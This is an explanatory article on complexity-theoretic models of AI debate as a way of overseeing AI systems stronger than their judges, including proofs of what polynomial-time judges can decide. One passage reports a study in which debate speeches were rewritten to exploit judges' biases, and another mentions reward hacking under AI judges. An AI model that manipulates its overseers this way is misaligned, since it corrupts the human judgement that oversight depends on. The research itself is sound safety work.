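# What complexity-theoretic models of AI debate imply about the value of a stronger judge

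## The debate game and four ways a judge can be stronger

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can work out more, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge weaker than either decides which of them has won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method and analysed it partly with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time, memory or other resources it takes to solve them. A complexity theorist models the judge as an algorithm with limited resources and proves which questions a debate can settle correctly.

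The need for a weak judge comes from how developers train AI systems. Many systems learn from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the system more likely to give answers that people rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, which they can sometimes do even for tasks they could not perform themselves, such as a robot's backflip. Irving and colleagues pointed out that on harder tasks an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice without help. Mathematics has already reached that point. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI on 6 October 2026, and a day later hardly any human had understood any of the proofs, as Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Some of the proofs came with certificates that a computer can check. Advice on medicine or public policy has no such certificates, so human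 judgement may be the only training signal available, and if people can be led to approve flawed answers, training will produce more of them. In a debate, an opponent as capable as the system that made the mistake points out the flaw, so the judge only has to recognise it.

### The rules, and a holiday

Under the basic protocol, or set of rules, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing". One debater's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as possible. Neither debater is told to lie, and both may give the same answer. The theoretical models usually have one debater argue for yes and the other for no, and the honest debater is the one whose side is true.

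Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with a judge who wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. The judge thinks Bali sounds warmer and leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look like the right choice until Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins. The judge had thought of neither the passport nor the expedited service. Because the judge's opinion changed with every statement, the debate continues even after the judge first feels sure, and stops only when a debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's opinion again.

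The debaters never discussed beaches, air fares or hotel prices. All the possible arguments and replies form a tree, and one debate follows a single path through it. The whole tree explains why Bali is the better choice, but it is far too large to show to anyone. A single path can be enough if the debaters are good at foreseeing which arguments will win. Alice chose the passport argument because it was her best chance, so her defeat there is evidence that she would have lost with other arguments too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) includes one of the paths not taken, in which Alice objects that Bali is too hot, Bob replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. Because a debate follows only one path, debaters may not change their story. If Alice answers "Bali" by proposing Hawaii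 instead, she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

Debate favours the truth only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. The mathematical models instead assume optimal play, under which each debater uses the best strategy available against every possible opponent.

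### Problems, proofs and oracles

Complexity theorists work mostly with decision problems, which are families of yes-or-no questions. "Is this number prime?" is a decision problem, with one instance for every number. The holiday question becomes a decision problem when phrased as "Is Bali a better choice than Alaska for this traveller?" Theorists study how fast the computation needed for an answer grows with the length of the instance, written n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps, grows much faster. For n = 100, n³ is one million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Polynomial time serves as a rough stand-in for what is feasible.

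P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. For example, to decide whether 300 given Facebook users are all friends with one another, a program only has to look up the 44,850 pairs.

NP contains the problems for which a yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), by the theorist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, given the whole network. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group (strictly, the size of the group has to be part of the question), but checking a given list of names is easy, as just described. The list is the proof, whoever supplies it is the prover, and the algorithm that checks it is the verifier. The verifier need not trust the prover, because if no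 such group exists, no list will pass. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the example of Sudoku, which, when extended to grids of any size, is also slow to solve but quick to check.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In one such problem, two players take turns naming cities from a list of n, and a table fixes which city may follow which. No city may be repeated, and the first player who cannot move loses. The problem is to decide whether the player who starts can force a win. A proof of the kind that NP requires seems out of reach, since a winning strategy must contain a reply to everything the opponent might do. An algorithm can still solve the problem with polynomial memory by trying every line of play in turn and reusing the same memory, because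 it only has to store the current line, which has at most n names.

NEXP is larger again. It contains the problems whose yes answers have proofs that a verifier can check in exponential time, and the proofs may be exponentially long. For example, the problem of whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match is in NP, and a finished colouring is the proof. If the map instead has 2ⁿ countries and is given only as a short program that computes whether any two of them share a border, a colouring is still a proof, but it has 2ⁿ entries.

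Each of these classes contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that NP is smaller than NEXP. They have not proved that P is smaller than NP, or even than PSPACE, though most believe it is. Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%, the day after AI systems had proved an algebraic analogue of that conjecture. Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, was equally confident in the conjecture but did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Irving and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time judge of optimal debaters can decide every problem in PSPACE, but if P and PSPACE were equal, the judge could do this without the debaters.

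An oracle is an imaginary black box that answers any question of a given type in one step, however hard the question is. Theorists use oracles to study what a machine could do with help that they cannot, or would rather not, model in detail. For example, a holiday-planning program might need to know whether a particular traveller would accept a twenty-hour flight for a warmer beach, and no formula gives the answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) treats human judgement as an oracle in this sense. The program is a plan in ordinary language, and each call to the oracle is one question put to a person.

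With these terms it is possible to state exactly what it means for a debate to settle a question. Let H(q, x, y) be the verdict of judge H on question q after Alice, who argues for yes, has stated x and Bob has replied y, with 1 for a win by Alice. Under optimal play Alice wins exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is some statement x to which Bob has no winning reply y. Longer debates add further alternations of "there is" and "for all". A problem is decidable by debate if the honest debater can force the right verdict on every instance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, wrote this as a pair of conditions, one for the instances where the answer is yes and one for those where it is no, and in both the honest side must have a winning reply to anything the other side writes. Neither condition depends on how hard it is for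 a debater to find that reply.

### What "stronger" can mean

In the 2018 model, the judge H runs in polynomial time, may read the whole debate and never makes a mistake. A judge could be better than this in at least four ways, and one that is better in one way need not be better in the others.

One way a judge can be stronger is to have more computing power, meaning more time or memory for its own calculations. A traveller with enough computing power could compare every destination on earth and would not need Alice and Bob.

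A judge can also be stronger by reading more of the debate. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of a hundred statements whose judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits the judge must read, because they consider human time among the most expensive resources in debate. The same judge is stronger in this sense with a week to read than with ten minutes.

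Judges also differ in the size of the step they can check directly. Every debate ends at a claim that the judge settles without further argument, here called a single step, such as the two-week passport service in the holiday debate. Irving and colleagues also described a harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. A specialist might be able to settle this immediately, but a layperson needs the debaters to continue until they disagree about something much smaller. If they agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, the judge can see that the free functor is unique too, without knowing what a functor is. It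 is less certain that every sophisticated argument breaks down into such steps, because people often reason with concepts they cannot formalise.

The last property is accuracy. The original paper describes its judge as "limited but free of error", but people make mistakes. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants each read one AI debate about a detective story and pick the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a familiar weakness, for example by adding jargon or length. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), averaged over debates in which that side accused the real culprit and debates in which it accused an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six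 AI judges, so the figure describes tactics selected to work, but a debater that trains to win would select its tactics in much the same way. These errors are systematic, meaning they recur whenever the same case comes up. A majority vote among people who share the weakness will not remove them, though it would remove occasional slips of attention.

Exponential computing power is the only improvement in the models that has no plausible human counterpart. A person who thinks ten or a thousand times faster is still a polynomial-time judge, because complexity classes ignore constant factors, and so is a person with a large computer. Greater intelligence would bring speed, but it would probably help most with the size of steps. More working hours or more colleagues would let a judge read more.

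Training can teach judges the concepts they need to check larger steps. It may also reduce their errors, though the evidence for this is mixed. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites encouraging results from forecasting, where brief instruction in probability improved people's predictions for a year or more and the best forecasters did better still in teams. It also warns that skill at judging an argument is different from knowledge of its subject. Liu and colleagues cite research in which even trained judges were prone to anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first information received.

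Software can strengthen a judge in several ways at once, at least where the argument is formal. The AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No mathematician will read all of it, or needs to in order to know that the proof is correct. Understanding the proof is a separate task that people have yet to complete, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026).

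Experiments seldom separate the four properties, and a judge's overall score can hide differences in them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested two AI judges that were each right about 85% of the time before seeing any debate. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79.0%, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. Human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. How much a judge knows beforehand is evidently a poor predictor of how much it will gain from a debate.

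A designer can also try to improve debate by changing the protocol instead of the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI judges in place of human ones, reports an experiment in which the researchers deliberately weakened the judge and gave the first debater an extra turn to answer its critic. With that turn, the weakened judge came close to the accuracy that the standard judge had reached without it. Changing the rules can therefore make up for at least some weakness in a judge, but a single experiment cannot show how much. The complexity-theoretic models allow a more exact version of the question, because in them one can hold the rules fixed and improve one property of the judge at a time. Does a stronger judge change which questions a debate can settle, or do the rules determine this almost entirely once the judge can reliably check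 single steps?

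## How a polynomial-time judge decides PSPACE problems

In the 2018 model, the judge H is always a polynomial-time algorithm. The set of problems that a debate can decide depends on how many statements the debaters make before H gives its verdict.

### From no debaters to a long debate

With no debaters, the judge computes an answer H(q) from the question q alone, so it can solve exactly the problems in P. Irving and colleagues compared this to supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce people's answers. However large the system is, it cannot go beyond what those people knew, except by smoothing out their random mistakes.

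If one debater, Alice, makes a single statement x, the judge only has to check x. The answer is yes if some x passes the check. Problems of this form make up NP, and one example is finding 300 people who are all friends with each other. The counterpart in machine learning is reinforcement learning, in which people reward good answers instead of supplying them.

A second debater helps when the judge cannot check Alice's statement directly. Suppose the question is whether some circuit with at most 500 components does the same job as a given circuit with 1,000. Alice presents a circuit x. If the circuits have 100 input wires, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many for the judge to try. So Bob names an input y on which he says the circuits differ, and the judge runs both on y. If Alice's circuit is correct, no such y exists and Bob loses. Alice again has a winning move exactly when ∃x ∀y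 H(q, x, y) = 1, and the problems of this form make up Σ₂P ("sigma-two P"), the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The holiday question has the same form if the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice must open with the best destination, since Bob would answer any other with a better one.

P is level zero of the polynomial hierarchy, NP is level one, and each further statement adds a level. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide PSPACE problems. In the game of naming cities, two debaters who disagree about whether the starting player can force a win play the game, and the judge checks that every move follows the table and that nobody repeats a city. Irving and colleagues made the same point about Go with a limit on the number of turns, where even a novice can check the rules and count the score.

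| Statements | The answer is yes exactly when | Class | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| k (fixed) | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, …, xₖ) = 1 | ΣₖP | k-round games |
| polynomially many | the same, with k growing with the length of q | PSPACE | games of variable length |

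Nobody has proved that any level of the hierarchy is larger than the one below it. If P equaled NP, every level would equal P, and the judge could settle alone any question that a debate with a fixed limit of a hundred statements could settle. Debates whose length grows with the question might still be useful.

### The proof in both directions

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer. Their proof is two sentences long because it relies on a textbook fact about quantified Boolean formulas.

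A Boolean formula combines variables that are true or false using "and", "or" and "not". In a quantified formula, each variable also carries ∃ ("there is a value") or ∀ ("for every value"), as in

∃a ∀b ∃c: (a or b) and (b or c) and (not b or not c).

In the debate version, Alice chooses the values of the ∃ variables and Bob chooses the values of the ∀ variables, in the order in which they appear. The judge then checks whether those values make the formula true. Alice wins this one by making a true and later making c the opposite of whatever Bob chose for b. The order matters because if Alice had to choose c before Bob chose b, Bob would win by giving b the same value.

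Any instance of a PSPACE problem can be translated in polynomial time into a quantified formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes. The judge translates the instance, reads the values that the debaters chose and evaluates the formula with those values, all in polynomial time.

Conversely, debates under these rules cannot decide anything outside PSPACE, whichever polynomial-time judge is used. An algorithm can work out who wins under optimal play by searching the tree of all possible debates one line at a time, as it can for the game of naming cities. At the end of each line, it runs H to see who won. On the way back up, it marks a position as a win for Alice if she speaks next and at least one continuation wins for her, or if Bob speaks next and every continuation wins for her. With 100 statements of 1,000 bits each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible debates, so the search takes exponential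 time. But the algorithm stores only the current debate (100,000 bits), a few notes and the working memory of H, so polynomial memory is enough.

The rules also limit the number of statements, and some questions need more than the limit allows. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but Irving and colleagues cite artificial games that last more than 10⁴⁷. They suggest letting a debater win by arguing that a question would take too long to settle. For example, Alice might claim that a game cannot be resolved in 100 moves and then play to delay the end, while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her claim was wrong.

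### Counting primes by halving

Few questions come as quantified formulas. Irving and colleagues also described a more natural protocol that repeatedly halves the subject of the disagreement, and illustrated it with the problem of counting the primes below 2ⁿ. An algorithm can test a single number for primality in polynomial time, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test. It can count the primes with little memory by testing the numbers one at a time and keeping a running total, so the problem is in PSPACE.

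Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and how many are in the lower half. The judge subtracts to get her implied count for the upper half. Bob points to the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and they repeat this process on that half until a single number is left.

Take n = 6, which gives the numbers from 0 to 63. There are 18 primes among them, but Alice claims 19.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob points to |
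|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 56–59 |
| 56–59 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 56–57 |
| 56–57 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 57 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 57 is prime. The judge finds that 57 = 3 × 19, so Bob wins. Wherever Alice had put the extra prime, Bob could have found it, because when two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false, and Bob can choose that half. If Alice had claimed the true total of 18 and given the true count for every half, the debate would have ended at a number she was right about, whichever halves Bob chose.

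The debate consisted of an opening claim and six halvings, each with one count from Alice and one choice from Bob, for a total of 13 statements. The judge only tracked the endpoints of the range, did six subtractions, tested 57 for primality and compared the result with Alice's last count, so it never had to count primes.

In general there are n halvings and 2n + 1 statements. For n = 100, the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers, and the judge does 100 subtractions and tests one number of at most 31 digits. The fastest direct method for counting the primes that Irving and colleagues knew of, published in 1987, takes roughly the square root of 2ⁿ steps, or about 10¹⁵ here. Doubling n to 200 would double the judge's subtractions but increase the direct method's steps to about 10³⁰.

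Halving works well here because the count for a range is the sum of the counts for its halves. An average over a large data set can be split in much the same way. With a million records, about 20 halvings lead to a single record, although the judge must also understand how the debaters describe each subset. Irving and colleagues were less sure about evidence that does not combine by a simple operation such as addition. For example, two trial witnesses who are each unconvincing alone can be convincing together if they never met, and neither half of the evidence shows this.

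### Long computations

Halving also lets a judge check a computation that runs for an exponential number of steps. The judge must be able to carry out one step, and the computation's state (everything in memory at a given moment) must be short enough to write down.

In one example, each step squares a number, adds one and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 1, 2, 5, 26, 77, 30 and 1, so the state after eight steps is 1. Alice claims that it is 26. Bob asks for the state after four steps, and she answers 10. Four steps from 10 do lead to 26, so her only false claim is about the first four steps, which lead from 3 to 5. Bob challenges that half. Alice correctly says that the state after two steps is 1, so Bob challenges steps three and four. She correctly says that the state after three steps is 2, which leaves her claiming that the fourth step turns 2 into 10. The judge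 squares 2, adds one, gets 5 and rules against her.

Eight steps took three halvings, and 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take 100. This sequence soon starts to repeat, so nobody needs a debate to settle it, but the protocol is the same for states with thousands of digits and a rule that has no shortcuts.

The same idea explains why every PSPACE problem translates into a quantified formula. Suppose an algorithm's complete state fits in s bits. It has at most 2ˢ different states, and if it ever returned to an earlier one it would go round in circles for ever, so it must finish within 2ˢ steps. (If it finishes early, treat it as staying where it is.) Write Rₖ(a, b) for the claim that state a leads to state b in 2ᵏ steps. Then

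Rₖ(a, b) = ∃m ∀(u, v) ∈ {(a, m), (m, b)}: Rₖ₋₁(u, v).

Here Alice names the midpoint m and Bob picks the half to examine. After s rounds the claim left is R₀, which covers a single step, so the judge can check it.

The protocol fails if the steps involve chance. Suppose the computation simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and Alice reports 100 heads. Bob can make her defend any single toss, but one toss landing heads is plausible, even though the whole sequence has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. In theory, a designer can repair this by including all the random numbers in the question, which fixes every toss in advance. Irving and colleagues doubted that real debaters could learn to play the resulting game, especially when small changes early in a simulation have large effects later. They left the search for a natural protocol open.

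### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem allows a different judge for each problem. The judge of the prime debate can subtract and test for primality, and the judge of the simulation can apply the rule for a single step. A single human judge, by contrast, might follow the same general instruction in every debate.

In principle, a single judge that can evaluate quantified formulas could decide every PSPACE problem, provided that someone else first translates the question into a formula. A programmer could write the translation for prime counting, but nobody knows how to write one for the holiday question. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* deals with this by assuming that the human follows a strategy suited to the problem, which amounts to giving the judge new instructions for each problem. The debaters could also suggest a procedure. Alice might propose halving, for instance,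 but she would first have to convince the judge that halving is a sound way to settle the question. Irving and colleagues warned that this might be impossible when the reasoning is unfamiliar enough.

The theorem also depends on optimal play. The judge checks only whether 57 is prime and, on finding that it is not, infers that Alice's count of the primes below 64 was wrong. This inference is sound only if Alice would never end up defending a false claim after starting with a true count. Suppose she correctly claims 18 primes but carelessly divides them into 12 and 6. Both counts are false, so Bob can point to either half, and she loses even though her total was right. Against a faultless opponent, one such slip is enough to lose, and an honest debater who errs at random in one round out of a thousand has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 halvings without a mistake.

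*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* makes the same distinction between trusting an answer and verifying it. A judge who knows that the debaters play optimally has good reason to trust the outcome but may be unable to confirm it independently. If the record of a debate were enough by itself to prove every yes answer, it would be the kind of proof that NP requires. Irving and colleagues give NP as the limit for a judge who assesses answers directly.

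Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no practical system plays optimally. Counting the primes below 2³⁰⁰ by the 1987 method would take about 10⁴⁵ steps, so no real debater could be sure of choosing the right half. Later work on doubly-efficient debate requires much less computation from the honest debater. For the original model, Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would still try to be honest and would merely miss some arguments, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument". A commenter on the essay argued that if optimal debaters can solve problems that no physical machine can solve, a safety argument about optimal debaters does not apply to any machine people could build. Another replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, just as engineers have more confidence in learning algorithms that provably converge under ideal conditions. That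 seems right, but the prime debate shows how quickly the guarantee can disappear when debaters play less than optimally.

The gain from debate also depends on PSPACE being larger than P, which remains unproved. If the two were equal, P would also equal NP, which lies between them, so evidence about P and NP matters here too. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about whether some choice of values makes a formula true, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero. The new algorithm beats that bound but still takes more than polynomial time. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, and raised it by one point when AI systems proved the algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, also in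 late 2026.

The algebraic proof gives no way to separate the ordinary classes, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). No one yet knows whether polynomial time is enough for every problem that, like the prime example, asks how many objects pass an easy test. Unlike Fortnow, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

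A more direct approach to separating P from PSPACE compares time with memory. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), Ryan Williams proved that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, can run in memory proportional to √(t log t). Ignoring constant factors, a computation of a trillion steps needs only about six million cells of memory, so memory is a much more powerful resource than time. Proving that memory proportional to t^ε is enough, for every ε > 0, would show that P and PSPACE differ. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity* (2026), Williams announced an extension of the result beyond multitape machines.

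This has limited practical importance. As Fortnow pointed out on Computational Complexity, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and the same is true of P and PSPACE. A judge who could count primes alone in n¹⁰⁰ steps would still be much better off with two debaters and n subtractions.

A more serious objection is that people cannot carry out arbitrary polynomial-time algorithms. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* observed that a person cannot multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P, but can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with problem size, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and attention.

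Halving answers part of this objection, since a person with a computer could easily judge the prime debate for n = 100. It helps less with a program that uses a gigabyte of memory and runs for 10¹⁸ steps. About 60 halvings would be enough, but each time Alice named a midpoint, she would have to give the judge a gigabyte of data, which is polynomial in size but more than any person could read.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only", not a description of human judges, and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They concluded that, at least in theory, an AI system can be limited by its own capacity and by how well people can train it, rather than by human supervision. They also inferred that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' ability matters in practice, and they left open whether people are above it. In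 the prime debate, a judge who can subtract and reliably tell whether a number is prime is above the threshold, but one who believes that 57 is prime is below it, because Alice can then win with her count of 19 however well Bob plays.

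## What more computing power for the judge adds

The judge in the last section could run any polynomial-time algorithm. If the debate keeps its polynomial length, the judge can be much weaker or much stronger without changing which problems it can decide.

### From checking clauses to polynomial memory

Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, a survey of the theorist Larry Stockmeyer's work, describes how weak the judge can be. Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true remains as hard as any problem in PSPACE even if the formula is only a list of short clauses. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or", and the formula is true if every clause is. Once the debaters have chosen values for the variables, the judge checks that each clause has at least one true entry.

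Such a judge can stand in for any polynomial-time judge H. After the debate, Alice makes one extra statement, in which she writes out H's whole computation as a list of bits. Each bit follows from at most two earlier ones by a single logical operation. If bit c should equal "a and b", three clauses enforce it:

(not c or a), (not c or b), (c or not a or not b).

A final clause requires that H rule for Alice. If H would have ruled for her, the true record satisfies every clause. If H would have ruled for Bob, any record that ends in a win for Alice contains a wrong bit, and the first wrong bit violates a clause. The weak judge therefore reaches H's verdict without running H. Alice's extra statement has polynomial length because H runs in polynomial time.

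The judge at the other end of the range has polynomial memory and no time limit. The tree search from the last section can run this judge in polynomial memory, however long the judge takes, so the class is still PSPACE. The same holds for every judge in between, including one who can solve any NP problem in a single step and one with a polynomial-time quantum computer, because a polynomial-memory algorithm can simulate them all.

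A judge with polynomial memory, however, could search the tree alone and work out who wins under optimal play before either debater speaks. Increasing the judge's computing power across this range does not change which problems the judge and debaters can decide together, but it reduces the debaters' contribution until they add nothing.

A judge with exponential time does not need the debaters. If debates have polynomial length, there are at most exponentially many of them, and the judge can evaluate them all itself in exponential time. With or without a debate, it decides EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, the class that a clause-checking judge can decide with two debaters, but nobody has proved that EXP is larger, so the extra computing power might add nothing.

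The theory therefore implies that a judge who makes no mistakes needs very little computing power to reach the threshold that Irving and colleagues inferred.

### What an NP oracle is worth

Computing power matters more when the number of statements is fixed. In the circuit example, Bob had to find an input on which Alice's circuit differed from the original. A judge with an NP oracle can check directly whether such an input exists, so Bob is no longer needed and the debate takes one statement instead of two.

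According to Fortnow, Meyer and Stockmeyer first defined the polynomial hierarchy in terms of oracles, while trying to classify the problem of whether a Boolean formula has a shorter equivalent. In their definition, level k + 1 contains the problems that would be in NP if the verifier could consult an oracle for level k. The last section's definition by alternating statements gives the same levels.

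A debate of k ≥ 1 statements before a judge with an NP oracle decides exactly the same problems as a debate of k + 1 statements before an ordinary polynomial-time judge. One extra statement is enough to replace the oracle, even though the judge can ask it many questions and let each depend on earlier answers. Suppose Alice speaks last in the original debate. She adds to her final statement a list of the answers she says the oracle would give, with a proof for every yes. Bob then gets the extra statement, in which he can refute a no by proving that the answer is yes. An ordinary judge can check all of this. If Bob speaks last in the original debate, the roles are reversed.

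Without debaters, a judge with the oracle falls between levels one and two. It can solve every NP problem and every NP problem with the yes and no answers swapped, such as whether a network contains no group of 300 mutual friends, but it can't solve any problem beyond level two.

A more powerful oracle can replace more statements. With an oracle for level 99, a judge who hears one statement can decide what an ordinary judge decides after 100. If the length of the debate can grow with the question, though, neither the oracle nor 99 extra statements would enlarge the class of problems the judge can decide. If P equaled NP, neither the oracle nor an extra statement would help in a debate of fixed length either. Fortnow notes that the hierarchy would also collapse if the whole of it equaled PSPACE. One of its levels would then equal PSPACE, so some fixed number of statements would be enough for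 every problem that long debates can decide.

An NP oracle also helps a judge without debaters estimate quantities. Stockmeyer proved that an algorithm with an NP oracle and random bits can estimate, with high probability, how many objects pass an easy test. The estimate can be within 1%, or within any margin that shrinks polynomially with the length of the question. Such a judge would reject a claim that there are twice as many primes below 2¹⁰⁰ as there are. But there are roughly 10²⁸ of them, so an estimate of this kind won't reveal that Alice's count is too high by one, whereas halving would. Exact counting appears to be much harder than estimation, since Seinosuke Toda later showed that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to exact counting.

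### Counting the judge's steps

Complexity classes do not distinguish between a judge who takes n² steps and one who takes n²⁰. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) made a finer comparison possible by studying algorithms in which one player chooses how to continue at some steps and an opponent chooses at others. These "alternating" algorithms are equivalent to a judge who reads a debate as it unfolds. Reading counts towards the judge's time, so a judge with t steps can follow a debate of at most t symbols.

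Chandra and colleagues proved two bounds, which hold up to constant factors when t and s are at least n:

- An ordinary algorithm with memory t can solve any problem that alternating time t can solve.
- Alternating time s² is enough for any problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve with memory s.

The first bound comes from the tree search. The second comes from the debate about midpoints, which takes s halvings, each with a midpoint of s bits. If s is 1,000, the debaters write about a million bits.

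The space hierarchy theorem states that an algorithm with substantially more memory can solve strictly more problems. For example, some problems need more than n² memory but no more than n²·⁵. A judge with n² steps cannot decide these problems by debate because they need more than n² memory, but a judge with n⁵ steps can because n²·⁵ memory is enough. The proof of this advantage does not depend on any unproved conjecture about P and PSPACE.

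Smaller increases also help, such as from n² steps to n³. Suppose a judge with n³ steps could decide no more than one with n². Take any problem that a judge can decide in n⁴·⁵ steps, and pad each instance with blanks to length N = n¹·⁵. The padded problem takes N³ steps, so by assumption N² steps, or n³, would be enough. By the same assumption, n² would be enough too. That is impossible, because n⁴·⁵ steps cover every problem solvable with memory n²·²⁵, and some of those need more than n² memory, which puts them beyond a judge with n² steps. So no single polynomial time limit covers all of PSPACE, even though every problem in PSPACE has some polynomial-time judge.

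These comparisons give the judge more time both to compute and to read a longer debate. Ryan Williams's 2025 result, that t steps of computation fit in memory of about √(t log t), helps separate the two effects. Suppose the debate is limited to ℓ bits and the judge then computes for ℓ² steps. Williams's simulation needs about ℓ√(log ℓ) memory for the judge, and the tree search needs another ℓ bits for the debate. The judge can therefore decide only problems solvable in slightly more memory than ℓ, the limit for a judge who only reads the debate. This suggests that extra time helps mainly by allowing a longer debate.

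The difference is even clearer for judges with limited memory. A judge with polynomial memory gains nothing from a debate of polynomial length, but Chandra and colleagues showed that the same judge can decide every problem in EXP if the debate can last as long as the judge can follow it. In checkers on an N × N board, for example, the judge only has to remember the current position, but a game can last for exponentially many moves. According to Fortnow, J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that deciding who wins is as hard as any problem in EXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. With a polynomial limit on the number of turns, the problem would be in PSPACE. Similarly, an exponential-time judge who can follow an exponentially long debate can decide every problem in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

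### Judges with very little memory

In *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz studied judges who, unlike those in the first part of this section, cannot go back over the transcript. Their judge can reread the question as often as it likes, but it hears the debate only once, one symbol at a time, and the debate may go on forever.

The first case is a judge with logarithmic memory, which is enough to store a fixed number of positions in the question. If the question has a million symbols, each position takes 20 bits. In the game of naming cities, this judge can check that each move follows the table, but it cannot remember which cities the players have already named. Without random bits, it decides exactly the problems in P. But if it could reread a transcript of polynomial length, it would decide all of PSPACE, because it could compare moves two at a time or look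 up the three values in a clause. A written record would help this judge more than a large increase in computing power.

A judge with constant memory has a fixed number of internal states, however long the question is. It can tell whether a string contains two zeros in a row, but not whether the string has as many zeros as ones. The problems such a machine can solve alone are called regular languages. Without random bits, debate does not let the judge solve any others, but it can save memory. In the automaton version of debate that Chandra and colleagues studied, a machine with k states can solve problems that take an ordinary machine up to 2^(2ᵏ) states, which is about 4.3 billion for k = 5.

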